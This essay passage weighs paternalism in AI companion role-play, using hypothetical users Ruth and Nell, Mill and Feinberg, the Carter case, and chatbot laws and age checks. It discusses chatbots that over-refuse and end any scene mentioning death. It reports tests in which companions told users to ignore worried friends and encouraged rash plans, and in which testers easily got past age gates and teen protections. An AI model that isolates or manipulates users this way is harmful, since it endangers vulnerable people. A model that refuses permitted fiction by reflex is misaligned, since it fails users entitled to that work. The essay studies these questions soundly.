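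Ruth's depression may distort her thinking, but a diagnosis doesn't by itself show that she can't decide for herself. Many depressed people manage jobs, mortgages and medical treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind leaves them unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Under the Act, making an unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity.

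Depression is most likely to interfere with the ability to weigh information. Someone may understand that most people recover and still be unable to believe that they will. So a person diagnosed with depression may still have capacity, but speaking clearly isn't enough to show it.

### Ruth in three states

In the first version of Ruth's case, the one used for most of this account, she sleeps well, sees friends at weekends and has thought about why she likes Victor. In the second, her mother has died and she has been depressed for two months. She is seeing a doctor, understands her condition and wants to keep playing. In the third, she stops writing as Victor's wife, tells the chatbot that she herself intends to die tonight, and asks it to continue the scene.

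| View | Calm and reflective | Depressed but competent | In acute crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto principle with a protected sphere | Play | Play | Play, if nobody else is affected |
| Soft paternalism | Play | Inform her, check the danger, then usually play | Stop the scene and find out more |
| Informed preference | Play, unless missing facts would change her mind | Uncertain | Almost certainly stop |
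| Self-binding | Follow any promise she hasn't calmly withdrawn | Follow a promise made for such times | Follow it, if she made one |
| Hard paternalism | Play, on present evidence | Limit play if the benefit is large and likely | Stop the scene |

Every view gives nearly the same answer for the calm Ruth, which is that the system should not refuse her. Good evidence of lasting damage might change a hard paternalist's mind, but not the mind of someone who believes in the protected sphere. Until such evidence exists, their disagreement does not affect how the system should respond to her.

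There is almost as much agreement about the crisis. Ruth's death would affect other people, so even the Pareto argument for continuing probably fails. Feinberg's test is strictest when the harm is death, and a person in acute distress is unlikely to meet it. Dworkin also describes the argument that, because we all know we are subject to depression, we would all agree in advance to short-term interventions against suicide, to find out whether someone is ill and to try to help. This argument would apply to Ruth even if she had never signed anything.

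Soft and hard paternalists could still disagree if her decision to die turned out to be calm, informed and settled, but a chatbot can't establish that in one conversation. Both would have it stop playing Victor, which interrupts a scene she can return to another day. They would also have it keep talking to her, because it can still speak plainly, offer a crisis line such as 988 and encourage her to contact someone she trusts.

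Different kinds of paternalist would reach different verdicts about the depressed Ruth. Suppose she keeps asking Victor to say that nobody would notice if she were gone. If she believes this, she is wrong about a fact, because her sister calls every Sunday. Arneson notes that a desire can rest on a factual mistake and would disappear if someone corrected the mistake. A soft paternalist may therefore interrupt long enough to question the belief. But if Ruth says instead that she deserves contempt, that is closer to a value judgment. A strong paternalist could override it as mistaken, but a weak one could do so only if it kept her from something else she wanted.

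A therapist might say that her low opinion of herself is a symptom, and that treating it as one of her values lets the illness influence the decision. That is plausible, particularly if she did not hold this opinion before March. But the same reasoning would let others dismiss any gloomy opinion held by a depressed person, including accurate ones, such as her view that the house is too quiet since her mother died.

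The informed-preference view is no easier to apply. Once recovered, Ruth might wish she had stayed away from Victor while depressed, or she might remember him as the only thing that got her through the evenings. If Ruth had left instructions before she became depressed, they would be the best guide available, but few people do this because they don't expect to become depressed.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which argues that chatbots should owe users a duty of loyalty and care like a lawyer's or doctor's, suggests asking how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on others. These questions can favour treating the same user differently on different nights. If Ruth, who is depressed, is tired and sad and wants an hour of a story she knows well, she risks a worse mood tomorrow. The chatbot should tell her so and then play. If on another night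 she starts asking for insults about her own life and mentions that she has stopped answering the phone, the danger is greater and her choice is harder to interpret. The chatbot then has good reason to pause the scene, ask her directly how she is, and drop those insults if her answer is worrying. Her diagnosis is the same on both nights, so it can't be what justifies the refusal.

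## Is the harm only the user's own?

The argument for deferring to Ruth rested on the assumption that her evenings with Victor affect nobody else. But they may affect her sister, who calls every Sunday, and a company is also involved, since its software generates every cruel thing Victor says.

### The people around her

In *On Liberty*, Mill anticipates the first objection, that people who seriously harm themselves also harm those who love or depend on them, because nobody is entirely isolated. He accepts this, but he thinks such conduct stops being self-regarding only when it breaches a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone else or creates a definite risk of damage to them. A man who squanders the money his family lives on wrongs them by depriving them of it, and he would wrong them just as much by putting it into a prudent investment. Mill also thinks a policeman should be punished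 for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk.

Suppose Ruth had a nine-year-old son who kept missing school because she stayed up with Victor until four in the morning. She would be failing him, and a teacher or social worker could step in. They would have the same reason to step in if she had stayed up studying for an accountancy exam, so her neglect is no reason to object to Victor in particular.

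Some conversations threaten other people more directly. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies after a mass shooting in Canada linked to AI chats, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The prosecutors want better safeguards against people using chatbots to plan such attacks. A user who cuts up imaginary enemies in a story is not planning an attack. But if he gives the victim a colleague's name and starts working out when the colleague gets home, the colleague's safety is at stake, and the user's own consent to the story is irrelevant.

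Grief is harder to deal with, because people can grieve for someone who owed them nothing definite. Cole (2026), in *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT*, writes about a forty-year-old man who allegedly came to rely on the chatbot emotionally. His former partner now wants to warn others. She had no claim on how he spent his evenings, but she still lost him. Mill says only that people whose bad habits cause their families grief deserve reproach for unkindness, and that the same is true when the habits are not bad in themselves.

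He has good reason to stop there. Parents may grieve when a daughter emigrates, leaves their religion or takes up climbing. If grief alone could justify overriding someone's choice, hardly any choice would be self-regarding, and people with possessive relatives would have the least freedom. Feinberg points out that if all self-harm seriously harmed others, the question of paternalism would not arise.

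Still, losing someone to suicide is far worse than watching them emigrate, and Mill allows limits on conduct that poses a definite risk of harm to others. On an ordinary night, the chance that a scene with Victor contributes to Ruth's death is minute, so her sister's possible grief adds almost nothing to the case for a limit. But if Ruth has said that she intends to die tonight, her sister faces a definite risk of a terrible loss. Ruth may also underestimate that loss. In *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide*, the law professors Binder and Chiesa (2019) note that people considering suicide may underestimate how much their death would hurt those who grieve.

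Small effects can add up. Feinberg imagines settlers under siege, who could all die if one defender withdrew. He thinks a society could approach that condition if, say, a tenth of its members gave up work for drugged daydreams. Companion chatbots might have a milder effect of this kind. In the trial at the University of British Columbia, texting another student relieved loneliness but texting a chatbot didn't, so every student who turns to a chatbot leaves the others one fewer person to text. Nobody has measured this effect, however, and it would be a strange reason to single out Ruth, who still does her clients' books.

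### The company as the other party

Feinberg separates single-party cases, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, from two-party cases, in which one person does something risky to another who has agreed to it. Ruth's looks more like a two-party case, even though she is alone in her flat, because the company that runs the model supplies Victor's half of the story.

American law treats hosting someone else's words differently from producing your own. Worldcrunch's *Chatbots and suicide*, by a technology law scholar, explains that Google can display old discussions of suicide without liability because the speech belongs to a third party. That argument is much harder to make about advice a chatbot gives in conversation. Although a stranger wrote Victor's description, the chatbot produced tonight's insult.

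Character.AI compared its position in the Garcia case to that of Ozzy Osbourne, whom parents sued after their son listened to one of his songs and died by suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. But the company can still change how Victor behaves, whereas a singer can't alter a song people have already bought. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the conduct Kentucky describes and mentions that the company had since added safety measures. One reporter's test is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the company having had some control all along.

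So the company is a second party, but that doesn't yet mean it wrongs the user. Feinberg relies on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person is not wronged by what they consent to. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) examines his use of the maxim and gives a demanding version that applies only to conduct the person has fully consented to.

In his example, a usury law punishes only the lender, but it also stops someone who urgently needs money from borrowing it at 50 per cent interest, which they are willing to do. If the law's purpose is to protect borrowers from a bargain they want, it is paternalistic towards them. A law that fined the company for playing Victor would treat Ruth in the same way. But if she had not validly consented, the company would be harming her without permission, and even Mill would allow the state to stop it.

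### What Ruth agreed to

For Feinberg, a person consents by asking for something or giving permission for it, and liking it is not enough. The permission covers particular conduct, and the person can withdraw it. Two men who agree to a grudge fight each accept the risk of being punched, but it would be odd to say they had also accepted the risk of being stabbed.

Ruth asked for a husband who despises his wife. If she writes that she, Ruth, doesn't want to be alive, she is no longer speaking as the wife, and she didn't ask for a sneer in reply to that. Nor did she ask Victor to mock her for something she told him about her real mother, unless she wanted the story to include it.

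But the software may not be able to tell. Feinberg thinks it is unfair to hold someone liable if they had no way of knowing that the other person's consent was defective. That is a fair defence for the company when "I can't do this any more" could come from either woman, but a poor one when Ruth has said plainly that she has stopped playing, or when the company could have checked for such statements and chose not to.

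Content the user never requested raises a different problem. Silence can sometimes amount to consent, as in an example Feinberg borrows of a chairman who proposes a meeting for Thursday, asks for objections and waits a full minute without hearing any. But when a chatbot's character suddenly attacks the user's character, the user reads about the attack before having any chance to object.

Feinberg allows acting on what a person would have said when somebody shoves a stranger out of the path of a truck, because there is no time to ask and the shove prevents a serious loss. Those reasons don't cover a company whose chatbot introduces a surprise killing into a story, since the software has time to ask and the killing prevents nothing. If the user later decides that the twist was fun, that is closer to forgiving it than to having consented.

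Applied strictly, though, this reasoning would ruin most fiction. One of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study enjoyed not knowing what would come next, and asking for permission before each murder would spoil a thriller. It seems more sensible to treat users as consenting to the surprises typical of the kind of story they chose. That would include a stabbing in a mafia plot, but not sexual advances from a character whom the user set up as a parent. A company that prevents those advances is therefore not overruling anyone's choice.

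### When a person urges suicide

Conrad Roy, an eighteen-year-old from Massachusetts, died by suicide in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, who was seventeen, at first urged him to get treatment, but in his last days she pressed him by text to kill himself. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 and sent her to prison for fifteen months. Binder and Chiesa found no earlier American case in which a court convicted someone of homicide purely for encouraging a person who then intentionally took his own life.

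In *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Carter's conviction on narrow grounds. The trial judge had found her texts reckless but did not think they caused Roy's death, because he was still acting on his own plan. When Roy then broke off the attempt, Carter told him by phone to resume it, although she knew how frightened he was, and she did not call for help. The judge concluded that this instruction caused Roy's death, and the higher court understood the judge to mean that it overpowered Roy's will. In Feinberg's terms, Roy had withdrawn any consent he had given.

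The finding about Roy's will mattered because people disagree about what it means to cause a death. Binder and Chiesa describe two views. On the first, people are responsible for all the probable results of what they do. On the second, responsibility stops at the next person's voluntary act, so Carter would be responsible only if Roy's last decision was no longer really his. If a court applied the second view to Victor's months of contempt, it might find them reckless but not the legal cause of Ruth's death. The nearest parallel to Carter would be a character that pushed Ruth to continue after she had turned back.

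The comparison is good in some ways. Carter was not there and used only words, and Roy had few other people to confide in, if any. A companion character can have the same place in someone's life. But Carter knew Roy and understood what she was telling him to do. Nobody at the company reads Ruth's message before Victor answers it, and no one behind Victor wants her to die.

That gap matters most for crimes that require intent. Forbes Solicitors' *Encouraging self-harm online* describes the first prosecution under a new UK offence of encouraging serious self-harm, in which a man admitted guilt, and asks whether a chatbot could be prosecuted next. The offence requires an intention to encourage, so prosecutors would have to find a person who had that intention. Recklessness fits a company better. In Massachusetts, it can be enough that an ordinary person would have recognised the danger. The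 company would then be at fault for releasing a dangerous product or ignoring complaints about it, rather than for any one thing Victor said.

Carter's final instruction was also unmistakable, whereas the character in Sewell Setzer's last chat urged him to come home. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* argues that an earlier reply, which many reports quoted only in part, reads in full as an attempt to discourage him. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cautions against any simple claim that a chatbot caused a death, since even psychiatrists lose patients who denied being at risk. A chat log would, however, show what was said, which was hard to establish in Carter's case because nobody recorded her last calls with Roy. The court relied heavily on a text she sent a friend two months later.

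The Massachusetts court also rejected Carter's free-speech defence. It held that the law was punishing reckless pressure on a vulnerable person, not general discussion of suicide or end-of-life conversations with terminally ill adults. Stories that depict a suicide would presumably be protected too. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in January 2020 (SCOTUSblog, *Carter v. Massachusetts*). Courts in other states may rule differently. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide because it violated the First Amendment.

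### Declining to take part

Even if Ruth has consented to everything, the company may not want to play Victor. Mill says we have a right to avoid people whose conduct we dislike, though not to make a show of avoiding them. They may suffer as a result, but he distinguishes this use of our own freedom from setting out to punish them. An actor whom Ruth wanted to hire as Victor could turn down the part on those grounds. A legal ban needs a better reason because it would also stop every willing actor.

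A company has a weaker claim to refuse than the actor does, since no employee has to speak Victor's lines. And if it sold Ruth a year's subscription by advertising characters like him, it owes her notice or a refund before it removes him. But it has no general duty to write whatever a customer asks for, any more than a publisher must accept every manuscript.

This becomes less convincing as Ruth's alternatives disappear. Mill says at the start of *On Liberty* that his principle limits "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as the law, so private pressure can also amount to control. If twenty apps rent their models from three developers, Ruth could lose Victor on all twenty because of a rule that those three adopt. Such a rule needs nearly as much justification as a law would, especially if the developers agreed on it together or a government pressured them into it.

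Ruth could still download an open model and run it herself, if she had the equipment and knew how. Even a company with a monopoly would not have to play every scene she asked for. The only hospital in a town should not turn patients away for their opinions, but it need not provide every treatment they demand. A company could refuse to encourage a real suicide however few competitors it had, because its reason for refusing would also justify a law.

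### Who profits when she stays

The company also has a financial interest in what Ruth chooses. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside, a clinician, says chatbots are designed to keep people engaged because the company gets more data the longer they stay.

Mill was uneasy about people who make money from other people's weaknesses. In *On Liberty*, he says society must tolerate gambling but is unsure whether anyone should be free to run a gambling house. He thinks sellers of strong drink have an interest in promoting excess, and that this justifies restrictions which would otherwise infringe liberty. Feinberg adds that consent doesn't clear a person who exploits someone else's foolishness for gain. Ruth may have no grievance of her own, but others can still criticise the company for taking advantage of her.

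Novelists and television producers also want people to come back, so the company's profit motive doesn't prove that Victor is harmful. But that motive is a reason not to take the company's word for what Ruth wants, particularly if its evidence is the hours she spends with Victor. It is also a reason to look closely at moments when her interests and the company's differ, such as when she tries to say goodnight.

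A company can also have selfish reasons for refusing. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that the threat of lawsuits could lead chatbots to respond in ways that stop distressed users from opening up and leave them worse off. Their subject is emotional support from general-purpose chatbots, but fear of lawsuits could also lead a companion app's maker to end any scene that mentions death. That would protect the company, but Ruth might learn not to mention death.

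### What is still her own business

Ruth's ordinary evening with Victor remains self-regarding because she asked for what he gives her, nobody depends on her at that hour, and the risk to anyone else is remote. The same is true of the man with his imaginary enemies and of a novelist who writes a self-harm scene with a chatbot. It is also true of Ruth when she is depressed but competent, as long as Victor's contempt stays within the story she wanted and she is not in serious danger.

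The woman whose gentlemanly companion turned controlling is in a different position, because she had not asked for that. A company that prevents it is stopping its own product from doing something to her, and doesn't have to judge how she ought to live. In an acute crisis, too, the harm is not only the user's own, because other people face a definite risk of losing her. Allowing insults to a fictional wife does not justify allowing them to a real woman who says she wants to die.

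## What changes when the user is a child or teenager?

Suppose Ruth's sister has a fifteen-year-old daughter, Nell, who role-plays with a mafia boss who keeps her character locked in his house. Ruth's sister may dislike this story as much as she dislikes Victor, but she has some authority over Nell's evenings that she doesn't have over Ruth's. Mill drew the same line in *On Liberty*, where he limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". But a fifteen-year-old already has some judgement, so anyone who overrules Nell should be able to say what hers lacks.

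### Judgement in calm and in heated moments

Teenagers can reason well when they are not under pressure. In 1982 the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 hypothetical medical decisions, and the 14-year-olds generally did about as well as the adults. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Basic thinking skills such as memory reached adult levels at about 16, but traits such as impulse control kept maturing past 18.

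Being with peers also affects how much risk teenagers take. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game, either alone or with two others their own age. The game rewarded players for driving on after a traffic light turned yellow, unless the car crashed. Playing with peers increased risk-taking much more among thirteen- to sixteen-year-olds than among adults over twenty-four.

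The difference between age groups is moderate. Ivy Defoe and colleagues (2015) pooled many experiments on risky decisions and found that adolescents took more risks than adults by 0.37 standard deviations. On a bell curve,

Φ(0.37) ≈ 0.64,

so the average adolescent took more risks than about 64 per cent of adults, and plenty of adults were more reckless than that adolescent.

When Nell decides on a Sunday afternoon whether to use a story app, she makes the calm kind of choice. When a character threatens at one in the morning to leave her unless she does as he says, her situation is closer to the driving game, although a chatbot may not sway her as friends would. By Feinberg's test, her decision to start a story could be nearly as voluntary as Ruth's, but her decisions during a heated scene are less so. This supports protecting her during the scene more than it supports keeping her out of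 it.

### A future she has not chosen yet

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg gave another reason for treating children differently. He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. A child can't yet choose a career or a spouse, but adults can violate her right to choose by closing off the options now. One of his main examples was schooling that prepares a child for only one way of life.

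By this argument, how long a story's effects last matters more than how dark the story is. A brief bad mood doesn't limit a teenager's future options. Failing a school year because she plays until four every morning would close off some of them, and her death would close off all of them. The company therefore has a strong reason to stop a scene when a young user is in danger, but only a weak reason to forbid an unpleasant villain.

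The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no childhood keeps every option open, because hours spent on the violin are hours not spent on football. Barring Nell from role-play would also close off an option if she would have discovered through it that she wanted to write novels.

The harder worry is how the role-play might shape what Nell expects of love. Ruth, at forty-one, can compare Victor with men she has known, but Nell may have only her parents and characters in books to compare with the mafia boss. He could plausibly influence her more for that reason, but no study described so far has followed teenagers long enough to find out.

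### What parents may decide

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that parents have authority because children need a close relationship with an adult who looks after them and makes some decisions for them. Nell's mother may therefore set a bedtime or delete an app. But this authority exists for Nell's benefit, so it doesn't cover everything her mother might like to control.

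A parent also knows things the company doesn't. Nell's mother knows whether Nell has always loved gangster films, and whether she has stopped eating with the family. But parents often don't know about the chats, and Megan Garcia said she had known nothing about her son's.

Telling parents more about a teenager's role-play isn't always safe. If a girl plays a captive because someone at home frightens her, an alert sent to that home could make things worse. Parents who know about the role-play may also disagree about whether to allow it. One mother might forbid a chatbot that plays a mafia boss, while another might think it no worse than the novels she read at fifteen. A company that bars all minors overrules the second mother as well as her daughter.

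### What teenagers can claim for themselves

English law has long recognised that a child's competence grows. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under sixteen can consent to medical treatment without a parent's agreement if she fully understands what it involves. The test depends on the child and the decision, so the same child might be able to consent to a vaccination but not to heart surgery. If some fifteen-year-olds may make medical decisions, it is hard to argue that none of them can choose a horror story.

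Teenagers also have a claim to privacy. Most parents would hesitate to read a daughter's diary without a serious reason, and a role-play transcript can be more revealing. If Nell knew that her mother received a copy, she would probably stop writing honestly or go somewhere else. But she may need an adult to know if she is in danger, so a reasonable compromise is to tell parents about a serious threat to her safety and keep the story private.

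Dark role-play may have some value for children and teenagers. In *The Uses of Enchantment* (1976), Bruno Bettelheim argued that children master their fears through the cruelty in fairy tales. His book is weak evidence because it relies on clinical interpretation rather than measurement. But teenagers on the Discord server that Blake and colleagues studied described dark characters in similar terms, and Przybylski and Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggression among fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds. In a story, Nell can be cruel, or stand up to someone who is, without a classmate getting hurt. We already let her do this in a school play or a notebook. A chatbot also improvises replies, which is a reason to supervise its use more closely, but that doesn't make her interest in villains unhealthy.

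### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under eighteen would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of it a day, a cap it planned to lower over the following weeks. The company promised other ways to use its characters, including videos, stories and streams, as Nolan reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). The main substitute was Stories, a feature in which users pick characters and a genre, then make choices as the plot unfolds.

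Guided fiction of this kind gives the user fewer chances to confess something, so a character is less likely to answer a confession badly. But the software also has fewer chances to detect that a user is in trouble.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". But she told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages while protecting privacy, and had not addressed how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had become emotionally dependent. Adults mourned when Replika removed erotic role-play, and a fourteen-year-old might take the loss of a favourite character at least as hard.

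A year later, no published study appears to show whether the barred teenagers are better or worse off, or where they went. When Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection, minors still held more than two million of its US accounts. But teenagers can keep an account for Stories, so we can't tell from this number how many evaded the ban.

Age checks on pornography offer a rough comparison. In American states that introduced them, David Lang and colleagues (2025) found that Google searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48 per cent. The searches came from people of all ages, and a teenager attached to one character may be less willing to switch. Still, some teenagers would very likely move to a less guarded companion app. Whether they would be in more danger there depends on the app. Character.AI was already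 among the worst performers in Liao and colleagues' simulated crises, and most of the general assistants did better.

### OpenAI's rule on fictional suicide

OpenAI chose to treat the same request differently depending on the user's age. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should not by default give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a fictional story that depicts a suicide. With teenagers, it would not discuss suicide or self-harm, even in creative writing. He added that if a user under eighteen had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

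The teenage rule, applied literally, would stop a sixteen-year-old from getting help with a school essay in the voice of Shakespeare's Juliet. It would also rule out a story about someone who survives a crisis, although such stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in trials. The rule's advantage is that the software doesn't have to judge whether a teenager's story is really about the teenager, a judgment it makes badly.

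In December 2025, OpenAI added more detailed rules for teenagers to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. That version excludes immersive romantic role-play with teenagers, and first-person sexual or violent role-play even when it isn't graphic. Presenting the request as fictional or educational doesn't lift these limits. Under these rules, Nell could not play the mafia boss's captive, however mild the scene, though she could presumably ask for help with a chapter about a captive. The distinction makes some sense, because the insults would be aimed at Nell herself only in the first-person scene.

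### What the laws forbid in a story

By June 2026, eleven American states had passed chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). When the user is a minor, most of these laws require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content, romantic interaction, emotional manipulation, claims to be human or sentient, and encouragement of self-harm (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

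Fictional violence is not on that list. Under a typical law, the mafia boss may threaten Nell's character but may not kiss her. This distinction roughly follows the evidence, since Kirk and colleagues' experiment found that warm chatbots increased attachment, and nobody has shown that a violent plot harms the average player. Most of the laws also exempt AI features built into video games, so the same character might be allowed to kiss her there. Such exemptions matter commercially, and technology companies have tried to get some of their main products excluded from state rules, as McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026).

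Companion chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Oregon requires companies to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", such as building romantic bonds with a child or telling her that the relationship will end unless she buys something (IAPP, *A view from DC*).

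California went further in Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law. According to a summary from the California State Senate, only a parent can change certain default settings, including limits on how much the chatbot remembers between conversations. A company can be liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery or content that draws a child away from family and friends.

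The limit on memory is especially useful in dark role-play, because it keeps the chatbot from using a child's real disclosures in later insults. The duty to alert parents could save a child whose parents don't know about the danger, but it is riskier for a child who is afraid of their parents.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, and he thought this might amount to a complete ban for children, according to DLA Piper (2025).

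The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban companion chatbots for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

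The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would bar under-eighteens from any "AI companion". A chatbot counts as one if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets either of two conditions:

1. It keeps expressing affection for the user, or takes part in conversations where the user discloses emotions.
2. It keeps up a persistent character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

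Nell's mafia boss would meet the second condition, and so would a kindly wizard who was her friend. The narrator of a dungeon adventure might not, because no relationship has to develop. So the bill would separate stories by whether they involve a relationship, regardless of how dark they are.

A separate offence covers chatbots of every kind. A company could be fined up to $250,000 if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that its chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The original bill also covered adults and used the broader words "encourages" and "promotes", which could have applied to a character who merely speaks well of violence in a story.

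Congress is considering other proposals. In June the House passed a child-safety package by 267 votes to 117, but it omits the duty of care that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four rival measures, some covering chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, and would require parental safeguards (News 12, 2026, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*).

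Australia regulates by type of content. Its online-safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect for chatbots in March 2026. The codes require companies to keep minors away from sexually explicit material, high-impact violence and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies must also check users' ages if a service could produce such material. These codes come closer to regulating dark role-play itself than the other measures described here.

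| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Nell's mafia boss |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (US) | Before the Senate | Forbidden altogether |
| Adam's Law (California) | Signed | No romance, and limits on time and memory |
| Oregon and Washington | In force from January 2027 | No romance or fostering of dependence |
| Australian codes | In force | No explicit sex, extreme violence or promotion of self-harm |

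### How a company checks an age

All these rules depend on knowing who is under eighteen. Asking for a date of birth is the cheapest method, but any child can enter a false one, so the GUARD Act would not accept it alone. It would accept an identity document, or age information from a bank, phone system or app store that has already checked one. Other methods use software to estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or from behaviour such as the topics they raise and the times of day they are active. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026, and lets adults it mistakes for teenagers prove their age.

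Estimates are least useful near the cut-off. In a 2024 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best face-reading program was wrong by 3.1 years on average on a large set of visa photographs. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. For someone aged seventeen and a half,

chance of an estimate of 18 or more = 1 − Φ(0.5 / 3.9) ≈ 0.45.

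Nearly half of such teenagers would pass. Some companies report average errors of about one year for teenagers, but about a third would still pass.

A company can add a margin by asking anyone who looks younger than twenty-five for proof of age. With the same 3.9-year figure, only about 3 per cent of people aged seventeen and a half would now pass without it, but roughly 74 per cent of those aged twenty-two and a half would have to show it. No threshold removes both errors, so whoever sets it has to decide how many adults to inconvenience for each child kept out.

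Checking documents is more accurate, but adults lose their anonymity. Under the GUARD Act, a company would have to freeze Ruth's account until she proved her age, and then recheck it periodically. She would link her legal identity to a service that holds everything she has written to Victor. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and that others may give up a service rather than identify themselves.

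The bill would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit and not share it. Those rules would reduce the danger but not remove it. In October 2025 Discord announced that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to settle a question about their age. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for documents, but it requires software to analyse everybody's conversations. When Pennsylvania's House passed a companion-chatbot bill in September, a senior Republican objected that it was invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

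### The case for a full ban

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, thinks nobody under eighteen should use a companion chatbot, and its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) rates the whole category "Unacceptable" for minors. Its testers examined Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab. The testers found it easy to get past age gates and Character.AI's protections for teenagers, and to draw companions into sexual role-play, some of it violent.

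Other results had little to do with sex or violence. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that companions supported plans to drop out of school or move out of home without preparation. When a tester mentioned that real friends were worried about how much the tester used the companion, companions advised against listening to them. A filter for dark themes would miss those replies, but a ban would prevent them.

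The organisation also surveyed teenagers and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion. Among users, 33 per cent had taken an important matter to one instead of a person. Thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds were significantly more likely to trust a companion's advice than those aged fifteen to seventeen.

The tests show what these products could do in early 2025, but not how often teenagers would get such replies in ordinary use. More reassuringly, 80 per cent of users in the survey still spent more time with real friends than with companions.

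The main opposition comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that a ban would violate free speech, exclude parents from the decision and take away companions that minors use as tutors or coaches. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The point about parents has merit, but parental controls do little for a child whose parents never switch them on. Neither the claimed benefits nor most of the harms have been proven for teenagers.

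If Common Sense Media's testers could easily get past the age gates, a ban enforced by similar gates would mostly stop children and teenagers who follow the rules. The organisation therefore also asks for stronger age checks, and an assessment of the ban has to include the burden of those checks.

Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that companies could build better products and that children should stay away until safeguards were stronger. Her argument is sound given what the testers found in 2025, but it might no longer hold if the products became safer. The GUARD Act's ban would still apply, however safe an AI companion became.

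### Whom an age limit misses

An age limit protects the wrong people if risk and age don't match. Take Character.AI's approximate numbers, two million American accounts belonging to minors and nineteen million belonging to adults. Suppose that dark role-play would put 15 per cent of the minors at serious risk, but only 5 per cent of the adults. Then

minors at serious risk = 2,000,000 × 0.15 = 300,000

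adults at serious risk = 19,000,000 × 0.05 = 950,000.

Each minor is three times as likely as an adult to be at risk, but about three quarters of the people at risk are adults, whom a ban on minors would not protect. The ban would also exclude 1.7 million young people who would not have been harmed. These percentages are invented, but adults would outnumber minors among those at risk unless a minor's risk was more than nine and a half times an adult's.

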